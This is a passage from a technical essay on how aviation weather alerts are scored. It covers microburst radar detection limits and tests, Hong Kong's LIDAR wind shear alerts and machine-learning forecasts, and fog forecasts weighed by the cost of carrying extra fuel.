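TDWR measures how fast rain and other particles move towards or away from the radar. In a microburst, air on the near side moves towards the radar and air on the far side moves away. The detector looks for this pattern and checks that there is a storm nearby. The FAA installed TDWRs at 45 airports in the 1990s. For smaller airports it chose the cheaper Weather Systems Processor (WSP), which adds wind shear detection to a radar that already tracks aircraft.

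Cho and Bennett (2023), in *WSR-88D Microburst Detection Performance Evaluation*, found no documented airliner accident attributed to wind shear at any airport with these systems since they began operating. The systems are probably only part of the reason. Weber, Cho and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Operational Alternatives to the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar (TDWR)*, also credit better pilot training and wind shear detectors on board aircraft. Accidents were rare even before the radars, so their absence is weak evidence of how many microbursts the radars detect.

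### What the two limits require

The FAA's limits depend on the system and on how much airspeed an aircraft would lose. Cho and Bennett list them:

| System | Loss of airspeed | Minimum POD | Maximum FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDWR | 20 knots or more | 90% | 10% |
| WSP | 20 knots or more | 70% | 20% |
| WSP | 30 knots or more (microburst) | 80% | 15% |
| WSP | 40 knots or more | 90% | 10% |

The radar's testers took the second TDWR target, which NCAR calls a "false alarm rate", to mean the FAR.

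At an airport with 100 microbursts, a detector exactly at the TDWR limits would have 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. A detector exactly at the WSP's microburst limits would have 80 hits, 20 misses and about 14 false alarms. A miss can destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm usually leads to a second approach, so the FAA can't have meant to treat a false alarm as at least as bad as a miss, even though both sets of limits allow at least as many misses as false alarms.

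The limits set a minimum standard for each error separately and don't specify how many extra false alarms are acceptable to prevent one miss. Suppose one detector has a POD of 92% and a FAR of 9.5%, and another has 99% and 12%. Only the first meets both limits. Yet for every 100 microbursts, the second has seven fewer misses and only about four more false alarms. It would be the better choice unless a false alarm were nearly twice as harmful as a miss. A method such as the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of acting with the loss avoided, would favour the second detector.

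The FAR limit is also harder to meet where microbursts are rare, because the FAR depends on the base rate. If a radar produced ten false alerts a year at any airport, its FAR would be 10% where it correctly detected 90 microbursts and 53% where it detected nine. The second airport would have no more unnecessary go-arounds than the first, but its radar would not meet the limit. The limits also do not cap the total time under alert, a measure of false alarms that matters at Hong Kong's airport.

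The limits treat a 60-knot loss the same as a 30-knot one and set no deadline for the alert. Cho, Frankel and colleagues report in *Wind-shear Detection Performance Analysis for MPAR Risk Reduction* that in practice the TDWR limits apply only to microbursts around the runways and within three nautical miles of the runway ends, along the take-off and landing paths.

### Retuning the radar at Washington National

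MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop the US wind shear systems, tested the TDWR at Washington National Airport on nine days between August and November 1994. Klingle-Wilson, Isaminger and Keohan (1997), in *Report on Product Performance for the Terminal Doppler Weather Radars (TDWRs)*, describe how a human expert examined the radar's wind data and marked each place where the wind changed by at least 10 m/s (about 19 knots) over no more than 4 km. The expert also checked that the pattern lay within a storm. A computer then compared the detector's alerts with these marks, counting an alert as a hit if it overlapped a marked event by at least 25%.

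The detector found 93.7% of the events, which met the required minimum, but 19.7% of its alerts were false, nearly twice the allowed maximum. Many of the false alerts were outside storms, and most came from noisy or contaminated data.

The researchers ran the same recordings through an upgraded version of the software with stricter settings. The wind difference needed for an alert rose from 7.5 to 10 m/s, and the pattern had to appear in more segments of the radar data. An alert also had to be within 3 km of a storm's centre instead of 20 km, and to touch or overlap the storm's outline. Klingle-Wilson and colleagues made the same comparison with recordings from Orlando and Memphis:

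| Airport and settings | Hits | Misses | False alarms | POD | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, original | 609 | 41 | 149 | 93.7% | 19.7% |
| Washington, retuned | 600 | 50 | 63 | 92.3% | 9.5% |
| Orlando, original | 1,087 | 41 | 143 | 96.4% | 11.6% |
| Orlando, retuned | 1,067 | 61 | 62 | 94.6% | 5.5% |
| Memphis, original | 1,175 | 61 | 170 | 95.1% | 12.6% |
| Memphis, retuned | 1,151 | 85 | 92 | 93.1% | 7.4% |

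All three airports met both limits after retuning. At Washington, the new settings removed 86 false alarms and added nine misses, so they were an improvement if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even ratio was four at Orlando and just over three at Memphis. If every miss were a serious danger, few people would accept the new settings at Memphis.

Klingle-Wilson and colleagues had a good reason to accept the lost detections. Most were wind shears too weak to count as microbursts, typically small and either close to the radar or at the edge of the area it scanned. The researchers expected no loss of performance over the runways and flight paths. The overall probability of detection (POD) doesn't show that most of the lost events were weak, because it gives weak and strong events equal weight.

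Washington also passed only narrowly. On 27 September, the retuned detector had 243 of its 600 hits and only 16 of its 63 false alarms. Without that day, the FAR would have been 11.6%, above the limit. On 21 November, the FAR was 46% and the stricter settings reduced the POD from 100% to 74%. The new settings were part of a general software upgrade, so the engineers may not have fitted them to these nine days, but a test on later storms would have been more convincing.

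The number of hits also overstates the amount of evidence. According to Weber and colleagues, testers scored TDWR on each scan, roughly once a minute, so one microburst could produce many hits. A detector that missed the first two minutes of a ten-minute microburst would have eight hits and two misses, but the hits would come too late to help a crew that landed in the first minute.

### Microbursts that the radar cannot see

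The expert at Washington worked from the same radar data as the detector. This is a fair way to test the detection rules, because a person can recognise patterns that the rules miss. But if a microburst left no clear trace in the data, neither the expert nor the detector would find it, so it would not count as a miss.

Campbell (1989) tested TDWR in two stages, first asking whether the radar could observe a given microburst and then whether the rules detected it. The radar might miss a very shallow outflow. It can also underestimate an outflow that is strongest across its line of sight, because it measures only motion towards or away from itself. The POD of the whole system is the share of microbursts that the radar can observe multiplied by the share of those that the rules detect. If these shares were 95% and 93.7%, the POD would be 89%, just below the limit.

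Microbursts can be less visible to radar in dry regions, where they may contain little rain to reflect the signal. Weber and colleagues estimated that almost every microburst near the airport would be visible to TDWR at wet sites, but only 85% at Salt Lake City. Case studies there found a POD of about 83%. In August 2006, a tower supervisor at Las Vegas reported dust swirling in a dry microburst while the TDWR display showed no alert.

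Other instruments can provide a more independent check. *Future enhancements to ground-based microburst detection* describes how researchers flew aircraft through more than 120 microbursts at Orlando and compared the measurements with the radar's detections. Such flights are expensive, though, and can cover only a small part of the area a radar scans.

### One detector as the standard for another

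Cho and Bennett wanted to know whether the US network of general weather radars, known as WSR-88D or NEXRAD, could also provide microburst alerts. They had too many cases for experts to mark by hand, so their ground truth was the alerts from the Integrated Terminal Weather System (ITWS), which combines TDWR data with other observations. Their test covered 14 airport regions and 181 periods from 2015 to 2022, and counted only losses of at least 30 knots.

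The results varied greatly with the distance between the weather radar and the microburst:

| Distance | POD | 95% interval for POD | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 km | 86.6% | 75.3–93.2% | 7.2% |
| 10–20 km | 97.2% | 93.8–98.8% | 4.9% |
| 20–30 km | 81.0% | 72.7–87.2% | 4.5% |
| 30–40 km | 53.1% | 44.7–61.3% | 20.3% |
| 40–50 km | 50.1% | 41.2–59.0% | 22.2% |

The radar's lowest standard beam points half a degree above the horizontal. Because of this tilt and the curve of the Earth, the middle of the beam is about 140 m above level ground at 15 km and 440 m at 40 km. Microburst outflow is often only a few hundred metres deep, so at longer distances much of the beam passes over it. The lower POD at the shortest distances is probably due to the radar giving no wind data for the first 2 km.

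Up to 30 km, the estimates meet the WSP's limits of at least 80% for POD and at most 15% for false alarms, although the interval for POD at 20 to 30 km extends well below 80%. A single POD for all microbursts up to 60 km away would have been misleading. It was 74%, which would make the radar look inadequate even at airports where it works well.

ITWS can be wrong, so comparing an alert with it does not settle whether the alert was correct. Cho and Bennett therefore adjusted the scores, assuming that ITWS detects 96% of microbursts and that the two systems make their errors independently. The adjustment raised the POD by only 1% but lowered the FAR considerably, although they write that it had little effect. At 10 to 20 km, their formula and published figures imply that 39 of 461 alerts, or 8.5%, had no match in ITWS. The adjustment lowers this to 4.9% by treating about two in five of the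 unmatched alerts as real microbursts that ITWS missed.

The result is sensitive to the assumed ITWS POD of 96%. Cho and Bennett cite earlier estimates from 92% to 99%. The same formula gives a FAR of 0.5% for a POD of 92% and 8.1% for a POD of 99%. Both FARs are within the WSP's limit of 15%, but only the lower one would meet the ITWS limit of 5%.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Cho and Bennett kept only cases in which the two radars' viewing directions were within 25 degrees of each other. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made both radars more likely to miss the same lopsided outflow. An event that both systems miss does not appear in the data, so shared misses make the POD too high. Both systems may also mistake other diverging winds, such as gravity waves, for a microburst. Cho and Bennett argue that such an alert is still useful because any strong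 divergence is dangerous to aircraft.

The cases came from a search of records of thunderstorm winds, hail, lightning and tornadoes near the airports. This was a practical way to find microbursts, but it left out most quiet days, when every alert would be false. The FAR in everyday use could therefore be higher than the measured one.

Their counting rules were more generous than Washington's in one respect. They merged repeated ITWS alerts for the same microburst into one event and counted an alert from the weather radar at any time during that event as a hit. Within 30 km, half of the matched radar alerts came no more than 26 seconds after ITWS's, but a few were about ten minutes late. By then an aircraft could already have landed or crashed. The delays were longer when forecasters had set the radar to scan near the ground less often, so changing the scan settings would help more than changing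 the detection rules.

### False alarms and trust

One argument for limiting false alarms is that people learn to ignore a system that is often wrong. Weber and colleagues write that false alarms reduce controllers' confidence in real alerts, but they did not test this directly. Investigators of the early accidents couldn't test it either, because nobody knew how often LLWAS was wrong. After a near-crash at Atlanta in 1979, the NTSB talked to the FAA about the advantages of recording the sensor data, which would have let investigators calculate a false alarm rate. The FAA rejected the idea as not cost-effective.

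The NTSB noted that badly placed LLWAS sensors set off false alarms. The National Research Council's *Low-Altitude Wind Shear and Its Hazard to Aviation* (1983) described the warnings that pilots received as inconsistent and of "questionable reliability", and called for recording and analysing the data.

According to AlabamaWX, a weather blog, the controller told the crew of Pan Am 759 of wind shear alerts in "all quadrants", and the captain advised the first officer to let the airspeed build up on take-off. The crew changed their technique but did not wait. Earlier false alarms may have influenced them, but the NTSB's letter gives other possible reasons. Pilots had to convert LLWAS wind readings into a headwind or tailwind in their heads. Another crew had met wind shear on take-off seven minutes before the crash and reported it, but the departure controller had not passed the report on.

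Interviews with controllers give more direct evidence of trust, although the numbers are small. Weber and colleagues asked staff at 14 airports what share of microburst alerts were false, and on what share of days with microbursts the alerts were sufficient. The average answers were:

| System | Alerts thought false | Days with sufficient alerts |
|---|---|---|
| WSP | 29% | 57% |
| TDWR | 8% | 90% |
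| ITWS | 3% | 64% |

The comparison between WSP and TDWR is consistent with the idea that false alarms reduce confidence. The ITWS results are not, because its users reported the fewest false alarms but were much less satisfied than TDWR users. Staff who considered the alerts insufficient often complained of missed events. Each average comes from only 8 to 16 people, and the airports differ in weather and traffic, so the table cannot separate the effects of false alarms from those of missed events.

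One controller at Syracuse estimated that 80% of the WSP's microburst alerts had been false before a software repair and less than 20% afterwards. Some false alerts had come "in clear skies and calm winds in the middle of the night". Controllers still had to pass on every alert, and according to Weber and colleagues, pilots had to go around, so the false alarms caused extra work and extra approaches.

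*Flight experience with windshear detection* examined about 248,000 Piedmont Airlines flights that had a windshear detector on board. It concluded that false and nuisance alerts were rare enough to maintain crews' confidence. But the data cover only one airline and one system, so they cannot show how crews would have responded to more frequent false alarms.

The evidence that false alarms cause harm is stronger for tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other influences on casualties. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The study did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ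 in ways the model did not include. Still, the effect was about as large as that of warning time, which suggests that accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes might not save lives.

*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

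These controllers could see both aircraft on their screens and judge the danger themselves, whereas most people who receive a tornado warning cannot see the tornado. A crew on approach can often see a storm, but not always the microburst beneath it, and has only seconds to decide. False alarms are therefore more likely to weaken the response to microburst alerts where crews may continue an approach than where airline rules require them to go around.

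## Wind shear alerts at Hong Kong airport

Hong Kong's airport uses the same type of radar as large US airports to find microbursts and other wind shear in rain. But most wind shear there occurs in dry air, where radar works poorly, so the Hong Kong Observatory, the city's weather service, also uses lasers. Its published tests mainly measure the share of pilots' wind shear reports that an alert covered and the total time alerts were in force. They do not apply limits like the FAA's 90% for detection and 10% for false alarms.

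### Wind over the hills of Lantau

The airport is on an artificial island just north of Lantau Island, which has peaks of more than 900 m. Southerly wind speeds up through the gaps between the peaks and slows behind them, so streams of fast and slow air lie side by side across the flight paths. An aircraft crossing these streams alternately gains and loses headwind.

About one flight in 500 has reported significant wind shear since the airport opened in 1998, according to the Hong Kong Observatory's *Windshear and Turbulence in Hong Kong* (2019), a booklet for pilots. "Significant" means a headwind change of at least 15 knots that lasts more than a few seconds. Wind over the hills causes about 75% of the reports, and sea breezes, which form in fine weather, cause about 15%. Storms, buildings and other causes account for the rest. Storms may cause a larger share of all wind shear than of reported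 wind shear, because pilots avoid them.

Wind shear behind hills can come and go within minutes. Lau, Shun and Lee (2002), in *Windshear and Turbulence Alerting Service at the Hong Kong International Airport*, describe half an hour on 17 March 2000 when half of the landing aircraft reported wind shear. One pilot reported a loss of 15 knots. Within two minutes another reported a gain of 25 to 29 knots. Two minutes later a third aircraft met no wind shear, so an alert would have seemed false to its crew. The next report was of a 15-knot gain.

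### How a LIDAR finds wind shear

A LIDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out infrared laser light and measures the light that dust and other fine particles scatter back. Particles moving towards or away from the instrument shift the light's frequency, which gives the wind speed along the beam. Fog, low cloud and heavy rain shorten the range, but the radar can take over in rain.

Hon and Chan (2021), in *Improving Lidar Windshear Detection Efficiency by Removal of “Gentle Ramps”*, describe the Observatory's system, which has issued automatic alerts since 2006. The LIDARs scan along the take-off and landing paths and produce a headwind profile for each path about once a minute, with a value every 100 m. A hand-written rule then does the following:

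1. Compare the headwind at points 400 m apart, then 800 m, 1,600 m and so on up to 6,400 m.
2. Keep every change, or "ramp", that reaches 14 knots.
3. Rank the ramps by severity, and issue an alert for the most severe.

For a headwind change Δ*v* over a length *H*, at approach speed *V*, the severity is

*S* = Δ*v*³ / (*H* × *V*)

A 20-knot change over 800 m scores about twice as high as a 25-knot change over 3,200 m, because the crew has less time to respond.

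The airport's warning system combines these alerts with others from the radar, ground wind sensors and weather buoys. Under the official rules for pilots in the Hong Kong AIP's *GEN 3.5 Meteorological Services* (2026), controllers pass on alerts for wind changes of 15 knots or more. The rules strongly advise pilots to stay out of the area when the change is 30 knots or more.

### Reports from flights that met nothing

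In March 2000, and again that August and September, the Observatory asked all crews to file a report even if they had not met wind shear, so that it could count false alarms as well as hits and misses. It received nearly 10,000 reports, from a third of all flights, and about 350 of them described wind shear.

Lau and colleagues reported that the alerts were accurate about 85% of the time and covered about 50% of the events. These rounded figures imply roughly the following counts:

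| | Wind shear reported | No wind shear reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 175 | 1,325 |
| **No alert** | 175 | 8,325 |

As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the accuracy is misleading, because never issuing an alert would have been right 96.5% of the time. The FAR was about 88%, so only about one in nine flights with an alert reported wind shear, although some of the others probably passed just before or after it. The alerts did have skill, since 1,500 random alerts would have produced only about 53 hits.

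The Observatory then wrote new rules, fitted them to the March reports and checked them on other months. By the end of 2001, alerts issued under these rules covered 80% of reported wind shear. Lau and colleagues do not say how much longer the alerts were in force, so readers cannot weigh the improvement against the extra time under alert.

### Alert time as the measure of burden

Outside such exercises, a FAR based on pilots' reports would depend on how many crews reported quiet flights, as it does for turbulence. The Observatory therefore uses the alert duration, which is the fraction of minutes in the period with an alert in force. This can be calculated from the warning system's log alone.

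Hon, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Application of Short-Range LIDAR in Early Alerting for Low-Level Windshear and Turbulence*, plot POD against alert duration and call the result an ROC curve. It is close to one when events are rare. For a base rate π,

alert duration = POD × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

If wind shear is present 1% of the time, a classifier with a POD of 65% and a false positive rate of 8% has an alert duration of 8.6%, nearly all of it false alarms.

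Alert duration also has weaknesses as a measure. It counts correct alerts as a burden, and it gives an alert on an empty runway at night the same weight as an equally long one during the morning rush. It also rises in windy months, so two alerting rules can be compared fairly only on the same runway over the same period.

Mainland China uses a different method, described in *An Evaluation Method for the Quality and Influence of Low-Level Wind Shear* (2026) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. A warning is correct if any aircraft reports wind shear while it is in force. It is false if none does and at least half of the flights proceed normally. If most flights break off and nobody reports wind shear, the evaluators do not score the warning, because too few aircraft flew through the area to check it.

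This is a sensible way to account for crews who avoid the danger, but it favours long warnings, because a single report is enough for a warning to count as correct, however many hours it lasted. At Lanzhou airport, the share of correct warnings rose from 30.8% in 2019 to 90.4% in 2024. Without the total warning time, it is unclear how much of that rise came from better forecasting.

### The cost of one more hit

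The long-range LIDARs can miss small disturbances behind buildings. In the summers of 2009 to 2012 the Observatory tested a short-range LIDAR on the roof of an exhibition centre beside one approach path. It scanned every 20 seconds instead of every two minutes. Chan (2013), in *Advantages of Short Range LIDAR in Windshear Alerting*, gives the hits, and the Hong Kong Observatory's web page of the same title adds the alert minutes:

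| | Existing system | With short-range LIDAR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 240 reports | 193 | 214 | 21 |
| Alert minutes | 18,188 | 20,592 | 2,404 |
| Alert minutes per hit | 94 | 96 | 114 |

Chan points out that hits rose by about 11% and alert time by a "comparable" 13%. The average alert time per hit barely changed, from 94 to 96 minutes, but each additional hit required about 114 minutes of extra alert time.

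The decision to add the instrument should be based on the figure of 114, because the first 193 hits and their 18,188 alert minutes would occur either way. The same reasoning applies to lowering a decision threshold. The strongest signals already trigger alerts, so a lower threshold adds only weaker ones, which are usually wrong more often. Suppose the next step down would add five hits and 3,000 alert minutes. Each new hit would add 600 minutes, but the average across all hits would rise only to 108, which might make the change seem acceptable.

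With only 21 additional hits, chance alone means the true average could be anywhere from about 75 to 185 extra alert minutes per additional hit. The improvement was real, since random alerts totalling 2,404 minutes would probably have caught fewer than one of the 47 reports that the existing system missed, even if the trial had lasted only one month each summer. However, the Observatory tried several detection rules, and if it published the results of the best one, the average could be higher in later use.

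In a further trial in 2013, Hon and colleagues found that a newer short-range LIDAR could detect 70% to 75% of reported wind shear with alerts in force about 10% of the time, compared with 65% and 8% for the existing system. The trial was too small to settle which system was better, because there were only 23 reports and the newer LIDAR detected just one or two more of them. Both long-range LIDARs were also out of service for most of the trial.

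The Observatory added the short-range LIDAR to its warning system in 2019. ICAO's *Short-Range Lidar Applications for Low-Level Wind Shear and Wake Vortex Monitoring* (2025) describes a newer unit near the south runway that does not yet issue alerts, because the Observatory wants more cases before it sets the criteria.

### Removing "gentle ramps"

Airlines and pilots in Hong Kong have asked for fewer alerts where that is safe. One complaint was about alerts for headwind changes that reach the threshold but build up smoothly over a long distance. At a typical landing speed, an aircraft takes about 39 seconds to cover 3 km, which gives the crew time to adjust.

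The Observatory added a filter for these "gentle ramps". It withholds a LIDAR alert if the ramp is longer than 3 km and the root-mean-square difference between the headwind and its running mean is below 1.2 knots. In one case from 2012, the headwind rose from 2 to 19 knots over 3.3 km, with a root-mean-square difference of 0.73 knots. The pilot did not consider the change significant. The original rule issued an alert, which the filter would have withheld.

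Hon and Chan tested the filter in daily use from March 2016 to December 2019, a period of 2,017,440 minutes with 1,557 valid pilot reports. The five busiest corridors, as the Observatory calls the arrival and departure paths, accounted for 1,528 of them:

| Corridor | Reports | Alert duration | Hits | Alert minutes removed per lost hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North runway, arrivals from the west (07LA) | 745 | 2.14% → 1.26% | 457 → 428 | 610 |
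| North runway, arrivals from the east (25RA) | 393 | 1.36% → 1.30% | 237 → 232 | 240 |
| South runway, departures to the east (07RD) | 162 | reduced | 77 → 77 | no hits lost |
| South runway, arrivals from the west (07RA) | 132 | reduced | 90 → 90 | no hits lost |
| South runway, departures to the west (25LD) | 96 | 5.24% → 3.86% | 66 → 61 | 5,600 |

The hit rate fell from 61.3% to 57.4% on 07LA, from 60.3% to 59.0% on 25RA and from 68.8% to 63.5% on 25LD. It stayed at about 48% on 07RD and 68% on 07RA. These rates are for the LIDARs alone. *Latest Developments of Windshear Alerting Services at the Hong Kong International Airport* (Chan, Shun and Kuo, 2010) puts the hit rate of the whole warning system at about 90%, so other instruments may have made up for some of the 39 lost hits.

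The last column shows how many alert minutes the filter removed for each hit lost. On 07LA, it removed about 17,800 alert minutes and 29 hits, or 610 minutes per hit. Keeping those hits would have required far more alert time per hit than the short-range LIDAR trial, which added 114 minutes for each additional hit. The filter was least effective on 25RA, where buildings cause short, sharp changes in the wind that it is not meant to remove.

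Hon and Chan instead divide the percentage fall in alert time by the percentage fall in hits, which gives 6.5 for 07LA and 3.5 for 25LD. By this measure, the filter worked better on 07LA. But their ratio equals the alert minutes removed per lost hit divided by the average alert minutes per hit before the change. That average was about 94 on 07LA and 1,600 on 25LD, so the filter scores lower on 25LD even though it removed nine times as many alert minutes per lost hit there.

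Comparing the rules with and without the filter on the same weather and reports was a strong design, but the reports are its weaker part. According to the Observatory's booklet, pilots tend not to report wind shear spread over 3 to 4 km, the kind the filter targets. If the filter withholds an alert and the pilot reports nothing, no miss is recorded. The low number of lost hits therefore supports the filter only if pilots are right that such wind shear is harmless.

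Pilots' judgements also sometimes differ from measurements. The booklet shows a landing on which the LIDAR and the aircraft's flight recorder both measured significant wind shear and the pilot reported none. Chan and colleagues show the opposite case, in which a pilot reported losing 20 knots but neither instrument measured a change of 15 knots or more.

### Forecasts up to three days ahead

All of these alerts describe wind shear that is already present. Air traffic managers need earlier warning because wind shear reduces the number of aircraft that can land in an hour. In April 2026 Hong Kong presented a learned classifier for this purpose to ICAO's regional group on aviation weather. ICAO's *Probabilistic Low-Level Windshear Forecasting for Hong Kong International Airport Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes the classifier, which gives a probability of wind shear for each of the next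 72 hours.

It uses XGBoost, the same tree-based method as the best clear-air turbulence classifier. Its inputs are chosen to suit the local causes of wind shear:

- wind speed and direction at the surface;
- wind speed and direction at the 925 hPa pressure level, roughly 750 m up;
- a forecast of any low-level inversion, a layer in which warmer air lies above cooler air;
- the probability of a sea breeze, from other learned models.

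The labels come from the airport's warning system, not from pilots. An hour counts as a wind shear hour if alerts lasted at least five minutes. The developers trained the model on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on data from April to December 2025, so neighbouring hours could not be split between the two sets.

The paper does not mention resampling, class weights or any other treatment of imbalance. Unlike SALAMA's raw output, the probabilities in the reliability diagrams are close to the observed frequencies, though slightly too low, so the developers either did not rebalance the data or corrected the probabilities afterwards.

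The model had a CSI of 0.4 at an "optimal" threshold, but the paper does not give the threshold's value. Air traffic flow managers have used the forecasts in a trial, mainly when a tropical cyclone is approaching. In September 2025, a forecast made two days ahead correctly gave high probabilities as Tropical Cyclone Tapah passed to the south. However, the probabilities stayed high for too long on 9 September because the weather model predicted the wind incorrectly. When the developers used the measured wind instead, the probability fell closer to the right time, which suggests that much of the error at long range comes from the weather forecast and not from XGBoost.

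### What the wind shear scores leave open

The good calibration is the most useful result, because managers can treat a forecast of 30% as roughly a 30% chance. The CSI is harder to interpret, because different mixes of misses and false alarms can give the same score. For every 100 wind shear hours, a CSI of 0.4 could mean 50 hits, 50 misses and 25 false alarms. It could also mean 80 hits, 20 misses and 100 false alarms, in which case most warnings would be wrong.

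The base rate is also missing, and it matters because always forecasting wind shear would give a CSI equal to it. It can't be worked out from the alert durations in the LIDAR study. Alerts in force on one runway 4% of the time could affect 4% of hours if they came in solid blocks, or 48% if they came in five-minute spells. A CSI of 0.4 would be impressive in the first case, but in the second it would be lower than the 0.48 from always warning.

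Alerts give the developers a label for every hour, which pilots' reports cannot do. But the scores then measure how well the model predicts alerts, including false ones. An hour with a brief microburst and four minutes of alerts would count as quiet. Such scores may suit traffic managers, who have to deal with the disruption from an alert whether or not it is correct, but they would not be enough to show that the model can warn a crew of danger.

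The test also left out January to March, although pilots report most wind shear in March and April. The paper gives a single CSI for all forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, so it does not show how quickly skill declines at longer lead times. It also does not compare XGBoost with a simple rule based on the forecast wind over Lantau. The developers acknowledge that the model is weaker for thunderstorms. Hong Kong has a separate thunderstorm service in which forecasters use their own judgement to issue notices up to 72 hours ahead, according to ICAO's *Report of the Fifteenth Meeting of the Meteorological Requirements Working Group* (2026).

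The Observatory published much fuller scores for a related XGBoost model that forecasts sea breezes. Poon and Chan (2025), in *Probabilistic Forecast of Runway Headwind Changes*, give its results at five thresholds for January to August 2023. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the cost of each step down:

| Threshold | POD | FAR | CSI | Additional false alarms per additional hit |
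|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.32 | – |
| 55% | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 45% | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

Poon and Chan also give the number of forecasts in each probability band, which implies a base rate of about 16%. Always forecasting a sea breeze would therefore give a CSI of about 0.16, far below the highest CSI of 0.56.

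The CSI is highest at a threshold of 30%, but that may not be the best choice for a traffic manager. A sea breeze can force the airport to reverse its runway direction, which stops traffic for about six minutes and eliminates three or four arrival slots. If being unprepared for a reversal does more than about three times as much harm as preparing unnecessarily, 15% is a better threshold than 30%. Managers cannot make that choice for wind shear until the Observatory publishes a similar table.

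## Fog forecasts and the decision to carry extra fuel

On 18 June 2013, two Boeing 737s flying to Adelaide, Australia, could not land because of fog that was missing from the forecast used to plan both flights. The crews diverted to Mildura, a regional airport about half an hour away, and fog formed there as they arrived. Both landed in conditions below the legal limits, one with less fuel than its required reserve, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Two Boeing 737s land below minima after diverting due to fog* (2016).

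An airline can guard against fog by loading enough fuel to reach an alternate airport. The extra weight makes the aircraft burn more fuel, at a known cost. Without the extra fuel, the crew may arrive to find fog and be unable to reach another airport. As with Hong Kong's sea breeze forecasts, the best warning threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does, but here an airline can put a price on much of that harm.

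### Two landings at Mildura

The full report, the ATSB's *Landing below minima due to fog involving Boeing 737s, VH-YIR and VH-VYK* (2016), gives times in Eastern Standard Time. A Virgin Australia flight left Brisbane at 06:38 with 91 people on board, and a Qantas flight left Sydney at 07:27 with 152. The forecast for Adelaide, issued at 03:03, showed light winds and scattered cloud, so neither flight had to carry fuel for an alternate. Both carried extra fuel anyway, about 940 kg on the Virgin aircraft and 1,300 kg on the Qantas one.

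According to an interim ATSB report, the Bureau of Meteorology, Australia's weather service, put the chance of fog at 5% the previous afternoon and 20% that evening, in a notice to airlines called a "code grey". International rules do not allow an official airport forecast to include a probability below 30%, so the 03:03 forecast left out the fog. A code grey does not require anyone to load extra fuel, and short-haul crews did not routinely consult it.

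At 07:00, 22 minutes after the Virgin flight took off, forecasters amended the Adelaide forecast to include a 30% chance of fog. The airline's operations staff saw the change but did not pass it on, because a short-range "trend" forecast issued at the same time predicted no significant change. Trend forecasts give only the most likely weather and may not contain probabilities. The 08:00 trend forecast included fog but predicted it would clear by 09:00. The next trend forecast without fog came out at 12:30.

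Mildura looked like a safe choice because its 09:00 weather report gave a visibility of more than 10 km, with the main cloud layer at 3,900 feet. Between 09:25 and 09:31, visibility fell from about 28 km to 1 km. The Qantas crew landed at 09:46 with their fuel reserves intact. The Virgin crew abandoned an approach at 132 feet because they could not see the runway, and by then they did not have the fuel to go anywhere else. They landed on their second attempt at 10:14, with the passengers braced for an emergency. Of the 8,800 kg of fuel on board at take-off, 535 kg remained when the crew shut down the engines.

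### Unwarned arrivals and false alarms

The landings led the ATSB to study how often airport forecasts fail. *The effect of Australian aviation weather forecasts on aircraft operations* (Wilson, 2017) compared every forecast for Adelaide and Mildura from 2009 to 2013 with the weather reports, then used hourly traffic figures to estimate how many arrivals each error would have affected.

The study uses two sets of weather limits. A crew cannot land when cloud or visibility is below the landing minima. The alternate minima are higher, and when the forecast is below them, the crew must have a contingency plan, usually extra fuel. The study counts an arrival in weather below the landing minima as an event, and a forecast below the alternate minima as a warning. Events include arrivals in thunderstorms and strong winds as well as fog.

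| Per year | Adelaide, airport forecast | Adelaide, trend forecast | Mildura, airport forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 51,241 | 51,241 | 4,849 |
| Arrivals in weather too poor to land | 115 | 115 | 51 |
| Of these, without warning | 15 | 27 | 3.6 |
| Arrivals with a false alarm | 3,160 | 2,387 | 612 |
| POD | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| False alarms per hit | 32 | 27 | 13 |

The last two rows follow from Wilson's figures. A warning followed by weather between the two sets of limits counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm, so the table does not give an exact FAR. But most flights with a warning could clearly have landed normally.

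Using Adelaide's airport forecast instead of its trend forecast would have prevented 12 unwarned arrivals a year but added 773 false alarms, or about 64 for each additional hit. Wilson writes that false alarms have no safety implications, only commercial ones. If so, the choice depends on whether preventing one unwarned arrival is worth the cost of about 64 unnecessary loads of fuel.

These figures are probably too favourable for a dispatcher, because they assume that the crew checked the forecast no more than two hours before landing. The Virgin flight was due at Adelaide at 09:20. A forecast checked at 07:20 would have shown the 30% chance of fog, so the flight would count as warned in the study, even though the fuel was already on board when that forecast came out. Wilson estimates that, for morning arrivals at Adelaide, each extra hour between checking the forecast and landing adds 2.3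 unwarned arrivals a year.

### The cost-loss rule

Let *C* be the cost of carrying the extra fuel, *L* the loss if the flight meets fog without it, and *p* the probability of fog. Suppose also that the fuel prevents the whole loss. The expected expense of each choice is then

load the fuel: *C*

do not load it: *pL*

Loading is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, which gives the rule

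load the fuel if *p* > *C*/*L*

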